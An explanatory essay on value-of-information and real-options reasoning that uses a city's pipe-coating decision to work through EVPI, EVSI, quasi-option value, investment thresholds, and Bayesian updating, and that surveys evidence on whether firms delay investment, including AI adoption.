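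In some other problems, ignoring uncertainty does almost no harm. *Stochastic Distribution Network Reconfiguration under Load Uncertainty* (2026) covers 12 test cases in which engineers choose the layout of a power network without knowing how much electricity customers will draw. Planning for average loads gave the same layout as accounting for the uncertainty in seven cases. The layouts differed in the other five, but the gap in performance was at most 0.0017% in the ten cases that the software solved fully. Presumably a layout that wastes little power at ordinary loads also wastes little at heavy ones.

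A full probabilistic analysis is expensive, and calculating EVIU exactly requires doing one, so it can't show in advance whether the analysis is worthwhile. ERDC, the US Army's engineering research centre, suggests in a 2010 report that analysts start with a rough estimate from whatever information they have, then scale the full analysis to the losses it might avoid. For the city or the plant, the rough estimate takes a few minutes. Using the average is enough if the payoffs are linear and the list of options is complete, but it may not be if there are capacity limits, walls, deadlines or other thresholds.

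### What it is worth to find out

A decision maker who takes full account of uncertainty still has to live with it. In the 1960s Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a measure of what it would be worth to remove it, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = E[max v(d, X)] − max E[v(d, X)]

The maximum is over the options d. In the first term, the decision maker learns X and then picks the best option for that value. In the second, they pick one option now and keep it whatever X turns out to be.

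Suppose the city could find out for certain, before deciding this year, whether the coating is harmful. With probability 0.75 it would learn that the coating is harmless, use it and gain £19 million. Otherwise it would reject the coating and gain nothing. Its expected gain would be £14.25 million, compared with £4.75 million if it used the coating without the information, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is £9.5 million. This equals the £38 million loss the city would avoid multiplied by the 0.25 probability of avoiding it. No study of the coating can be worth more than £9.5 million to the city, and one whose results take a year to arrive is worth less.

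| Probability of harm | Best choice without information | Expected value of that choice | EVPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Coat | 19 | 0 |
| 0.10 | Coat | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | Coat | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| 0.33 | Either | 0 | 12.7 |
| 0.50 | Refuse | 0 | 9.5 |
| 1 | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Information is worth most at the break-even probability of one third, because the city is most likely to make a mistake that matters there. Its value falls to zero when the probability is zero or one, since the city already knows the answer.

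EVPI and EVIU measure different things, and either can be larger. If the manufacturer knew demand in advance, it would build exactly enough and earn 3 a unit, for an average of 300, which is also the naive forecast. EVPI is therefore 300 − 150 = 150, nine times the EVIU. EVIU is larger in *Securing the Flow* (2026), which covers energy stockpiles and shipping routes that might face blockades. There, planning on averages adds 1.35% to the expected cost, while perfect information about which blockade is coming would save only 0.027%, because the best plan without that information already allows for every blockade considered.

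Real studies are imperfect. Suppose a laboratory test catches 60% of harmful coatings and never raises a false alarm. The chance of an alarm is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and after an alarm the city refuses the coating. The test comes back clean the other 85% of the time. This includes the 10% of cases in which it misses a harmful coating, so after a clean result the probability of harm falls from 0.25 to 0.10/0.85, or about 0.12, and the city goes ahead. The expected value with the test is 0.75 × 19 − 0.10 × 38 = 10.45, compared with 4.75 without it, so the test is worth 5.7.

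That is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Writing Y for the result of the study, the general formula is:

EVSI = E[max E[v(d, X) | Y]] − max E[v(d, X)]

The inner average is over what remains uncertain once the result Y is known, and the outer average is over the results the study might produce. Subtracting the cost of the study gives its net benefit. If the test costs £1 million, its net benefit to the city is £4.7 million.

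False alarms quickly reduce the test's value. If the test also flags 20% of harmless coatings, the city will refuse a harmless coating with probability 0.15 and lose 19 each time, which halves the value of the test to 2.85. At a false-alarm rate of 40%, an alarm raises the probability of harm only to one third, the break-even point. The city has no reason to act on the alarm, so the test is worth nothing, although it still catches 60% of harmful coatings.

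### Learning one thing at a time

Most decisions depend on several unknowns, and a study usually addresses one of them. The expected value of partial perfect information is the value of learning one quantity exactly while the others stay uncertain. Its formula is the EVSI formula with Y standing for the exact value of that quantity.

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, illustrate the value of resolving uncertainty with an invented choice among three flood-protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. Adding expected damage brings the totals to €18.3 million, €15.8 million and €17.1 million, so the €15 million system is the best choice. Learning the strength of that system is worth only €81,000, while learning the strength of the cheapest is worth €459,000, because the cheapest might turn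 out strong enough to be the better choice. Learning the strength of the most expensive system is worth nothing, because even if it never failed it would cost €17 million, more than the expected total for the €15 million system.

The worst flood the system will face is also uncertain, and no study can reveal it in advance. EVPI is €2.3 million if it includes knowledge of that flood, while perfect knowledge of everything research could settle would be worth €0.92 million. Straub and colleagues prefer the lower figure as a ceiling on research spending, and it does seem fairer.

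The value of learning two quantities together need not equal the sum of the values of learning each alone. Suppose a harmful coating does damage of either 10 or 50 a year, with equal probability, instead of a certain 30. Learning only the size of the damage would be worth 2.4 to the city, since it would refuse the coating if the answer were 50. Learning only whether the coating is harmful is worth 9.5, and so is learning both. A city that knows the coating is harmful will refuse it whatever the size of the damage, because even the smaller damage cancels the whole gain.

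Health economists have used these measures for decades, mainly to judge whether a treatment needs more research, and Straub and colleagues are surprised that engineers seldom do. They applied the method to a cost-benefit study, still under way, of flood basins along the Danube in Bavaria. One basin would cost €41.8 million and has an expected net gain of €6.8 million. Research could reduce the uncertainty in 14 factors in the calculation, and the researchers give results for three. Knowing the exact ratio of indirect to direct damage would be worth €215,000. Knowing the true heights of the dike crests would be worth about €200, and knowing how fast water pours through a broken dike would be worth nothing.

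Those figures depend on how close the decision is to breaking even. The researchers used a discount rate of 2%. At 1%, the basin's expected gain rises to €27.7 million, and the value of learning any of the 14 factors drops to almost zero. The values peak at a rate of about 2.5%, where the basin breaks even, just as the values for the city peak at a probability of one third.

### Information that cannot change the choice

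The main rule, as ERDC explains, is that a study has value only if its result could change the decision maker's choice. The rule is hard to apply because people naturally want to study whatever they are most unsure of.

In Switzerland, the national body responsible for radioactive waste compared three sites for an underground store. One of its 13 criteria was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Straub and colleagues, one of whom works for that body, found that this probability depends heavily on how fast the rock is rising. An ordinary sensitivity analysis would therefore put rock uplift near the top of the research list. But faster uplift raises the probability at all three sites, and the site called Nördlich Lägern remains the safest at every rate considered, so learning the uplift rate has no value for choosing a site on this criterion. The same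 holds for every other uncertain factor in the model.

A test can provide good evidence and still be worth nothing if its result would not change the decision. Suppose the city can buy the cement lining, which has a guaranteed value of 11.4, and the laboratory's test catches half of all harmful coatings instead of 60%. A clean result lowers the probability of harm from 0.25 to 0.14. The coating is the better choice only if that probability is below about 0.13, so the city buys the cement whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing. With a test that catches 60%, a clean result lowers the probability to just below the threshold, and the test is worth 0.76.

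In Texas, a perfect forecast of the coming storm would be worth $121 million to a planner with $50 million to spend on walls, but only $10 million to one with $600 million. About $619 million is enough to give every exposed building a wall high enough for the worst storm, so knowing which storm is coming wouldn't change what the planner builds.

A study with zero decision value for the current choice can still be useful. It may reassure residents, and a neighbouring city closer to its own break-even point might pay well for the same result.

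Leaving the coating's harm out of the total distorts the decision and also removes the reason to do the research that would expose the mistake. Engineers who leave it out are in effect on the top row of the EVPI table, where the probability of harm is 0 and information is worth 0. If a laboratory offers them the test for £1 million, they will turn it down, and on their own assumptions they'll be right. An engineer who put the probability at 0.25 would pay for it. Without the test, the city coats its pipes, no evidence arrives, and the harm stays out of the total.

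Substituting a best estimate also makes a test look pointless, even where the substitution seemed harmless. An engineer who enters the harm as a certain 7.5 sees nothing left to learn about it. The EVIU for the coating is zero only while the city's options are to coat or refuse. If the city can also test first, for £1 million, the best plan is worth 10.45 − 1 = 9.45. The engineer skips the test and gets 4.75, so the EVIU becomes 9.45 − 4.75 = 4.7.

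Less extreme overconfidence can also make further research look less valuable than it is. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, point out that this happens in many risk problems because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow and to neglect surprises. An engineer who thinks the coating is "almost certainly fine", and puts the probability of harm at 0.05, would value perfect information at 1.9 instead of 9.5. A zero like the Swiss one is also only as reliable as the ranges the experts supplied.

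### Units and assumed probabilities

One objection to all these measures is that their units can be meaningless. Decision analysts often score outcomes by utility, a number that reflects how much the decision maker cares about each outcome, and the scale is arbitrary. ERDC's report, for example, gives the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. The city's outcomes run from −£38 million to £19 million, so on that scale an EVPI of £9.5 million becomes 9.5/57, or 0.17. If the scale is extended to a worst case of −£95 million, the same EVPI becomes 0.08.

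So readers can learn almost nothing from an EVIU or EVPI in raw utility units. It has to be in units they can compare with the cost of a study. For a city that dislikes risk, that means finding the price at which it would be indifferent between buying the information and doing without. Units other than money can also work. The plane example uses minutes, and the Swiss analysts used the probability that the waste is exposed.

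A more serious objection is that all these numbers depend on the assumed probabilities. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) tests how much this matters with a standard model of a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. With one reasonable set of probabilities, the drug beats standard care and perfect information is worth about £329 per patient. Iskandar then varied the evidence on the drug's effect, the patients' baseline risk and their risk of dying in hospital, which gave 12 defensible sets of probabilities. Across these sets and mixtures of them, the value of perfect information ranged from £84 to £514 per patient, and in some cases standard care beat the drug.

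Iskandar's remedy is to report the range and compare it with the price of the research. Research priced at £50 per patient is worthwhile under every set of probabilities, but at £800 it never is. At £250 the answer depends on the assumptions, which a single figure of £329 would have hidden. Somebody must still judge which sets of probabilities are defensible.

The city can do the same with its three chemists, who put the probability of harm at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45. EVPI is £3.8 million for the most optimistic and £10.45 million for the most pessimistic. It peaks at £12.7 million when the probability is one third, a mixture of their estimates that none of them proposed. Iskandar's maximum also came from a mixture. A perfect test would be worth buying at £3 million whichever chemist was right, but not at £13 million on any of these views.

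This doesn't mean the city should pay to describe the disagreement more carefully. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that quantifying uncertainty about probabilities, as official guidance urges risk analysts to do, often has no value of information. The coating's worth in £ million is 19 − 57p, where p is the probability of harm. Because this is linear in p, three equally credible opinions that average 0.25 give the same expected worth, £4.75 million, as a single firm estimate of 0.25, and a better account of the spread wouldn't change the decision. But finding out which chemist is right would be worth about £2.2 million, because in one case out of three the city would refuse the coating and avoid an expected loss of £6.65 million.

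## The value of waiting when adoption cannot be undone

Perfect information is worth £9.5 million to the city only if the answer arrives before the first year begins, and research usually takes longer. Suppose a national laboratory is already testing the coating, will publish a conclusive answer in a year, and will charge the city nothing for it. If the city waits for the answer, its only loss is a year with bare pipes.

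If the city waits, there is a 0.75 chance that it learns the coating is harmless. It then coats its pipes and saves 10 in the one remaining year, which is worth 9 today. If it learns the coating is harmful, it leaves the pipes bare. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 = 6.75, while coating now is worth 4.75. Coating now is a mistake despite its positive expected value, because the city gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

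The gap of 2.0 is the value of waiting. By waiting, the city gives up an expected gain of 2.5 in the first year but avoids the loss of 20 that a harmful coating would cause in the second. That loss has a probability of 0.25 and is discounted by a factor of 0.9, so avoiding it is worth 4.5.

The same comparison works for any probability of harm p. Waiting gives up 10 − 30p and avoids a loss worth 0.9 × 20p, or 18p. The two are equal when p is 10/48, about 0.21. When the city had to choose between coating now and never, it could accept any probability up to one third. With the option to wait, it has to be 79% sure that the coating is safe before coating now, instead of 67%.

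The laboratory's work also changes what the city should do when the coating looks bad. At a probability of 0.4, applying the coating now loses 3.8 on average, and a city that expected to learn nothing would refuse it. But the laboratory has a 60% chance of clearing the coating, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4.

### Two measures with similar names

Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) studied the value of waiting in decisions about developing wild land. If a government dams a scenic canyon, it can't get the canyon back, and the reasons for keeping it may become clearer with time. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that a standard cost-benefit calculation ignores this and is therefore biased against conservation. Arrow and Fisher called the missing term quasi-option value.

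McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) examined the value of waiting in firms' investment decisions, and Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought the idea to a wide audience. Both works treat a firm that can invest later like the holder of a financial option, who has the right but not the obligation to buy something at a set price.

Fisher (2000) argued that the two measures were equivalent, and Mensink and Requate (2005) replied that they were not. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, works out the exact relation between them with a two-period model that fits the city's problem.

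Quasi-option value is the value of learning while adoption is deferred. If the city deferred and learned nothing, it would coat its pipes next year anyway and gain 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. With the laboratory's answer it gains 6.75, so the quasi-option value is 4.5. The value of waiting compares deferring with adopting now, which gives 2.0.

| Probability of harm | Coat now | Defer without learning | Defer with learning | Quasi-option value | Value of waiting |
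| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 13.3 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 1.8 | −5.2 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.40 | −3.8 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

In the bottom row, 3.8 of the 9.2 is a loss that the city could avoid by refusing the technology. Dixit and Pindyck count only the remaining 5.4, which is what the freedom to wait adds to the better of adopting now and never adopting.

Traeger shows that the expected value of adopting now has to exceed both the quasi-option value and the value of being able to adopt later, added together. At a probability of 0.25, the quasi-option value is 4.5, and the chance to coat next year is worth 2.25 even if the city learns nothing by then, so the hurdle is 6.75. Coating now has an expected value of 4.75, so the city should wait. Using the quasi-option value alone as the hurdle would wrongly lead it to coat.

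The top row could mislead in the opposite way, because quasi-option value is positive there even though the city should coat at once. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain that quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, which assumes the decision maker has already chosen to defer. At a probability of 0.10, the laboratory's report is worth nothing to a city that chooses well, because the city will have coated the pipes before the report appears. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

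Fisher and Hanemann also worked through a partly invented case. Botanists searching a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco had found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year and resists several major viruses. Developing the land before then would have destroyed the plant. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit. They measured that benefit as the combined gain to buyers and growers of corn, with a maximum of $6.82 billion. The expected future benefit was $3.11 billion from development and only $0.76 billion from preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value was $0.33 billion, and they concluded that development should go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

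The large gap between $3.11 billion and $0.76 billion drops out of the calculation because the land can still be developed in the next period. The researchers chose the probabilities themselves, so the example is a poor guide to the real value of that hillside. Bulte and colleagues made a more realistic estimate for forests in Costa Rica, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* summarises. They found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

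### Why only possible bad news is a reason to wait

If a harmless coating would save the city 40 in the second year instead of 10, coating now would be worth 25 and waiting 27, so the value of waiting would still be 2.0. If the savings stay at 10 but a harmful coating would cause a net loss of 40 in the second year instead of 20, coating now would be worth 0.25 and waiting would still be worth 6.75, so the value of waiting would rise to 6.5.

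Irreversibility matters only if some possible news would make the adopter want to undo the decision. Ben Bernanke called this the bad news principle in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). In the good outcome, a city that coats now benefits just as a city that waits does, so improving that outcome raises the value of both choices equally. Only in the bad outcome would the early adopter wish it had waited.

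The principle applies to the choice between adopting now and waiting, but in the choice between waiting and refusing for good, only good news matters. At a probability of 0.4, waiting is worth 5.4, and all of that value comes from the chance that the laboratory clears the coating.

The best decision can therefore differ between two technologies with the same average cost. The expected harm is 7.5 a year throughout the table, so coating now is always worth 4.75.

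| Yearly damage if harmful | Probability of harm | Wait for the answer | Value of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.5 | 4.5 | −0.25 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 6.75 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 0.125 | 7.875 | 3.125 |

A rare, severe harm gives the city a stronger reason to wait than a common, mild one. An engineer who enters the harm as a certain 7.5 misses this difference and would coat now in all three cases. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves a general version for firms deciding when to install AI systems. Spreading out the possible outcomes while keeping their average the same doesn't change the value of installing now, and it can raise but never lower the value of waiting.

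Good news becomes a reason to wait if early adopters miss out on it. The city, for example, could not use next year's improved coating if it had already coated its pipes. In Tewari's model, a firm that installs AI today captures only a share of later improvements, and the share depends on how easily it can swap in a new AI model. With one set of illustrative numbers, waiting is worth 0.014, while installing now is worth −0.098 if the firm captures 20% of the improvement and 0.358 if it captures 80%. The prospect of better AI can therefore make a firm more interested in the technology but less willing to install today's version.

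Tewari's model also includes a pilot, which is worth 0.117 with the same numbers because it builds skills that the firm can use later. The model leaves out the extra cost of a flexible design. Tewari calls the numbers illustrations, not estimates. He or she works for a firm that invests in AI companies.

### How far the value must exceed the cost

The laboratory gives the city one conclusive answer on a known date. The value of many other technologies changes a little every day, as prices, demand and performance change. For these, McDonald and Siegel, and later Dixit and Pindyck, worked out how far the value must rise above the cost before it is best to adopt.

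Suppose a firm can pay I to adopt a technology worth V today. The value V grows at an average rate g and fluctuates at random with volatility s, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. With a volatility of 20%, the value moves by less than roughly 20% in about two years out of three. The discount rate r is higher than g. The firm can adopt whenever it likes, but only once, and it can't get its money back.

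1. The only thing that changes over time is V, so the firm's plan must be to adopt when V first reaches some trigger level T. The problem is to choose T.
2. Consider a promise to pay £1 on the day that V reaches T. It is worth less than £1 now, because that day may be far off or may never come. On the way from V to T, the value has to pass every level in between, so the discount for the whole journey is the discount for the first part multiplied by the discount for the second. Since only proportions matter, the promise must be worth (V/T)^b for some number b.
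3. To find b, treat the promise as an investment. Its worth has to grow at the discount rate on average, or nobody would pay that price for it. The quantity V^b grows at an average rate of ½s²b(b − 1) + gb, so b must solve ½s²b(b − 1) + gb = r. One solution is above 1. The other is negative, and would make the promise worth more the further V was below T, which is absurd.
4. The firm's plan is worth (T − I) × (V/T)^b. Raising T by 1% increases the profit T − I by about T/(T − I) per cent, but lowers the worth of the promise by about b per cent. At the best trigger the two effects cancel, so T/(T − I) = b.

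Rearranging the last equation gives T = I × b/(b − 1), so the firm should adopt when the value reaches b/(b − 1) times the cost. The ordinary rule of adopting when the value exceeds the cost would set this multiple at 1. Tewari's version of the model uses the equation for b in step 3 and shows that higher volatility always lowers b, which raises the multiple.

| Volatility | Multiple with no growth | Multiple with 2% growth |
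| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 2 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 6.7 |

These multiples use a discount rate of 4%. At a volatility of 20% with no growth, b is 2, so a firm facing a cost of 100 should wait until the value reaches 200. If the value is 150 today, adopting now gains 50, while waiting for 200 is worth 100 × (150/200)² = 56.25. If the value is 110, adopting now gains 10 and waiting is worth 30.25.

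Waiting until the value reaches 200 is better on average than adopting at 150, but the firm may never adopt. If the value has no expected growth, it has a three-in-four chance of ever rising from 150 to 200. In the remaining quarter of cases the firm gets nothing, and an observer could accuse it of dithering over a project that was worth 50% more than it cost.

The top row shows that uncertainty does not account for all of the multiple. The value there grows at 2% a year with no volatility, so the firm already knows the future and learns nothing by waiting. It still does best to wait until the value is double the cost, because delay reduces the present value of the cost faster than that of the benefit. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find a similar term in a model of pollution under certainty and interpret it as the value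 of flexibility.

The formula gives the city only limited help. The city's coating is either harmful or harmless, and one report will reveal which, so there is no fluctuating value to watch. The multiples suit a firm deciding whether to build a plant whose product varies in price. They also depend heavily on volatility, which a firm can estimate from market prices for oil but would mostly have to guess for a new technology.

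### What has to be true for waiting to pay

The case for waiting depends on how the cost of undoing adoption compares with the benefit lost by delay. Suppose that next year the city could strip a harmful coating from its pipes at a cost of c. Coating now would then be worth 9.25 − 0.225c, which is better than waiting as long as c is less than about 11. A harmful coating would do net damage of 20 in the second year, so the city would still choose to strip it at a cost of 11. Adoption can therefore be quite expensive to undo and still be better than waiting.

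Waiting is also worthwhile only if the city is likely enough to learn something from it. If the laboratory might not finish within the year, and the city would coat next year even without a result, waiting is worth £2.25 million plus £4.5 million times the chance that the laboratory finishes. This is better than coating now only if that chance is above about 56%. The same formula applies to a study that is certain to finish but catches only a share of harmful coatings, with no false alarms, if that share replaces the chance of finishing. The laboratory test that catches 60% of them is worth £5.7 million if the city has its result before the first year. If the result takes a year, waiting for it is worth £4.95 million, only £0.2 million more than coating now.

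According to the OECD, delay gains nothing if nobody can find out what is unknown. Even when somebody can, waiting helps only if the evidence can arrive without adoption. For example, a drug company that postpones its trials learns nothing about whether the drug works, as Crouzet, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, points out.

Finally, waiting has value only if the opportunity lasts. If the contractor will coat the pipes only this year, waiting means refusing, and the city should take its 4.75. If the offer might survive, the city should wait only if the chance of survival is above about 70%, since 0.7 × 6.75 is roughly 4.75. In the continuous version, a 10% chance each year that the opportunity will disappear, perhaps because a rival takes it, has the same effect on b as adding 10 percentage points to the discount rate. At a volatility of 20% with no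 growth, this cuts the multiple from 2 to about 1.5.

A year's delay is also worth more when an irreversible commitment lasts longer. If the pipes had three years left instead of two, waiting would still give up only the first year's 2.5, but it would avoid two years of damage from a harmful coating, worth 8.55. The city would then have to be about 84% sure that the coating was safe before using it at once.

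### When inaction is irreversible too

Everything so far assumes that the city can leave its pipes alone for a year and lose only that year's savings. This assumption is often false, which is the main objection to using the value of waiting to argue for caution. Suppose bare pipes will corrode this year in a way that no later coating can repair, at a cost of 3. Coating now prevents the corrosion, so its value rises to 7.75, while waiting is still worth 6.75. The city should therefore coat now.

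In this case, learning still favours delay, but the corrosion outweighs it. Learning can also favour acting early. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) considers a polluted lake. Cutting the pollution doesn't necessarily bring the trout back, because another species may have taken their place, and nobody knows exactly when the damage becomes permanent. An authority that controls the pollution and then learns that the lake was in no danger can let the pollution resume, but if it does nothing and then learns that the damage was about to become permanent, it is too late to prevent it.

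Suppose a city discharges sewage into a lake and could rent a filter for 3 a year. There is a 0.1 probability that the lake is fragile, and if it is, any year without the filter would destroy its fish for good, at a cost of 40. If the city expects to learn nothing, renting the filter for two years costs 3 + 2.7 = 5.7, more than the expected loss of 4, so the city does not rent it. Now suppose research will show within a year whether the lake is fragile. The city can rent the filter for a year and renew only if the lake is fragile, at an expected cost of 3 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 3.27. This is less than 4, so the prospect of learning makes the filter worth renting.

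Fisher and Hanemann (1986) give a correction that covers both kinds of case. It is the value of future information if you act now, minus its value if you don't. In Arrow and Fisher's model, as with coating the pipes, information is worthless once you have acted, so the correction always favours waiting. For the lake, information is worthless once the fish are gone, so the correction favours installing the filter.

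When information is useful both to those who adopt now and to those who wait, the correction for expected learning can favor either choice. Suppose the coating causes no damage in its first year, but has a 0.4 probability of releasing a chemical in its second that does 50 of damage. A city that expects no research should wait a year before coating. Waiting is worth 9, because the pipes will be replaced before the damage starts, whereas coating now is worth 10 + 0.9 × (10 − 20) = 1. Now suppose research will identify the chemical within the year, and that a treatment costing 5 can then stop it. Coating now is worth 10 + 0.9 × (10 − 0.4 × 5) = 17.2, so the city should coat immediately, because it expects to know how to prevent the damage.

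Epstein (1980) showed in general terms that the prospect of learning need not favour caution, and that its effect depends on the shape of the payoffs. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) proved that learning makes early development less likely, but their proof covers only an all-or-nothing choice and assumes that developing the land reveals nothing about its value.

Climate policy is the best-known case with irreversibility on both sides. Opponents of early action have argued that governments should wait for better science before sinking money into cutting emissions. Pindyck's model partly supports them, because it finds that delaying the investment is best when the future cost of pollution is more uncertain. But carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and each year's delay adds to the stock. The OECD points out that a decision tree for climate policy has to include the extra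 warming that occurs while governments wait.

Kolstad (1996) and Ulph and Ulph (1997) studied the problem with two-period models. According to Saphores and Carr's summary, whether the prospect of learning calls for lower emissions today depends on technical assumptions about preferences and about how learning resolves the uncertainty. Ulph and Ulph left out the irreversibility of investment, so their model covers only one side of the problem.

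Saphores and Carr include both irreversibilities and make the stock of pollutant uncertain. If that uncertainty is small, the two irreversibilities have opposing effects and there is no simple rule. If it is large enough, the best policy is to cut emissions immediately. One reason is that damage in their model rises faster than the stock, so wide swings in the stock raise the average damage. Pindyck assumed uncertainty about the cost of a given amount of pollution and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. An argument for waiting must therefore specify what is uncertain and which mistakes would be harder to undo.

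### Do people and firms wait?

The best-controlled evidence on whether decision makers wait as long as they should comes from a laboratory. In *Learning to Wait* (2009), Oprea, Friedman and Anderson had volunteers watch the value of an investment move at random and decide when to pay a fixed cost to invest, knowing that the opportunity might vanish at any moment. The treatments differed in how the value moved and how soon the opportunity was likely to vanish, so the value at which it was best to invest differed too.

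Where the best trigger was only a little above the cost, volunteers invested close to it. Where it was higher, they invested too early, although they did wait longer in the treatments where, in theory, they should have. By the last 20 rounds, practice had corrected much of this error. A city coats its pipes only once, so it cannot learn from repeated attempts and quick feedback as the volunteers did.

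A survey about Clear Lake in Iowa suggests that people value the chance to learn. Corrigan and colleagues (2008), whose study the OECD describes, asked residents what they would pay to improve the lake's water, and compared paying now with having the option to wait a year and learn more. The payment people wanted for giving up that option exceeded 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents, and the large figure may partly reflect a general reluctance to commit money.

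The strongest evidence from firms' actual investments is Kellogg's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (2014), on oil drilling in Texas. Drilling is about as irreversible as an investment can be, because a firm cannot recover the cost of drilling by selling the hole. Kellogg inferred the expected volatility of oil prices from the prices of options on oil futures and compared it with how much firms drilled. When expected volatility rose, firms drilled less, by roughly the amount that is optimal in theory. Kellogg also found that ignoring volatility would have cost them a significant amount.

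This evidence supports the investment threshold in a setting that suits it, since oil firms can look up the price every day and the price changes whether or not they drill. It is weaker evidence about technologies with unknown harms, where there is no market measure of the uncertainty and a firm may not know that it has a reason to wait.

Economists have recently looked for the same behaviour in firms' response to AI. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, a paper for Britain's Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), Reyes (2026) measured uncertainty by the share of newspaper articles that mention AI, the economy and a word such as "risk" or "unpredictable". Reyes then used monthly data from January 2016 to April 2025 to estimate how American share prices, wages, hours, employment and industrial output responded to that uncertainty.

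After a typical jump in uncertainty about AI, share prices fell by about 1.1% and hours worked by nearly 0.2%. Wages fell by about 0.1% at first and later by almost 0.2%, and industrial output dipped briefly by about 0.2%. Employment hardly changed. Reyes suggests that firms may be keeping their staff because they don't yet know which skills AI will replace and which it will make more valuable. That would be a form of waiting, because a firm that dismisses experienced workers can't easily get them back.

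The data can't confirm this, since none of the series measures adoption or investment. The estimates are also fragile. The general volume of news about AI and the economy explains 99% of the variation in the uncertainty index, so Reyes identifies the effect of uncertainty from the remaining 1%. The published margins of error are 68% intervals rather than the more usual 95%.

In *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the interest that American companies pay on their bonds. They had 308,248 monthly observations on 10,245 bonds from 800 firms between 2021 and 2024. Using a score for how much of each firm's work generative AI could do or assist, they compared highly exposed firms with less exposed ones before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

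After the release, each additional standard deviation of exposure added 0.06 to 0.08 percentage points to the premium a firm paid over government bonds. The average premium was about 1.5 percentage points. Other researchers had found that the share prices of highly exposed firms rose. Gandhi and colleagues argue that both happened because AI gave these firms an option to reorganise their workforce, with unknown costs and chances of success. Shareholders gain most if the reorganisation goes well, while lenders bear part of the loss if it goes badly.

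This is good evidence that investors priced in the uncertainty, but it doesn't show that firms delayed. The paper even cites evidence of the opposite. Layoffs in the technology sector rose from about 95,000 in 2024 to more than 170,000 in 2025, which it treats as a sign that firms are already using the option.

*Awaiting the prompt?* (2026), by Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues, bears more directly on waiting. According to Tewari, it finds that firms with more exposed workforces cut investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022, and the researchers attribute this to the option to wait. But higher borrowing costs also reduce investment, and the bond study found that exposed firms did face them, so the fall in investment can't by itself show which was the cause. If firms were waiting, they should resume investing once the uncertainty clears, but it is too soon to check.

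## How the best choice changes as evidence arrives

Evidence about a new technology usually comes from one test at a time, and many of the tests find nothing wrong. Such a result is still evidence of safety, and it is stronger the more likely the test was to detect a harm if one existed.

Suppose the city starts with a 0.4 probability that the coating is harmful, and the laboratory's test catches 60% of harmful coatings and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 coatings like this one, 400 would be harmful and the test would catch 240 of them. The other 760 would pass, including 160 harmful ones. After a clean result the probability of harm is therefore 160/760, or 0.21. If p is the probability before the test and s is the share of harmful coatings that the test catches, the probability after a clean result is:

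p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

This is an example of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is easier to apply to odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, because each clean test multiplies the odds by 1 − s. Here the odds start at 0.67 and fall to 0.27, 0.11 and 0.04 after one, two and three clean tests, which correspond to probabilities of harm of 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04.

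The city can't count on this reassurance in advance. Before the first test there is a 76% chance that the probability will fall to 0.21 and a 24% chance that it will jump to 1, and the average weighted by those chances is still 0.4. If the city's estimates for many products nearly always fell, with hardly any alarms, its starting estimates would be too high.

Clean tests also settle some disagreements. The three chemists who put the probability of harm at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45 would lower their estimates to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 after three clean results. The highest and lowest estimates would still differ by a factor of more than seven before rounding, but the chemists would probably agree about what to do.

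All of this assumes that each test of a harmful coating has an independent 60% chance of detecting the harm. If the laboratory instead misses 40% of harmful coatings because it never looks for one particular chemical, the first clean result lowers the probability of harm to 0.21 and further clean results don't change it.

### When to stop testing

Now suppose that the pipes are not due for replacement, and the coating works for two years from whenever the city applies it. Each test is free, and its only drawback is a year's delay. Coating is worth 19 − 57p when the city applies it, which is positive when p is below one third. One clean test lowers p well below that, but the city should wait for three clean tests.

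| Clean tests before coating | Probability of harm by then | Value of coating at that point | Value of the plan today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 18.0 | 7.2 |

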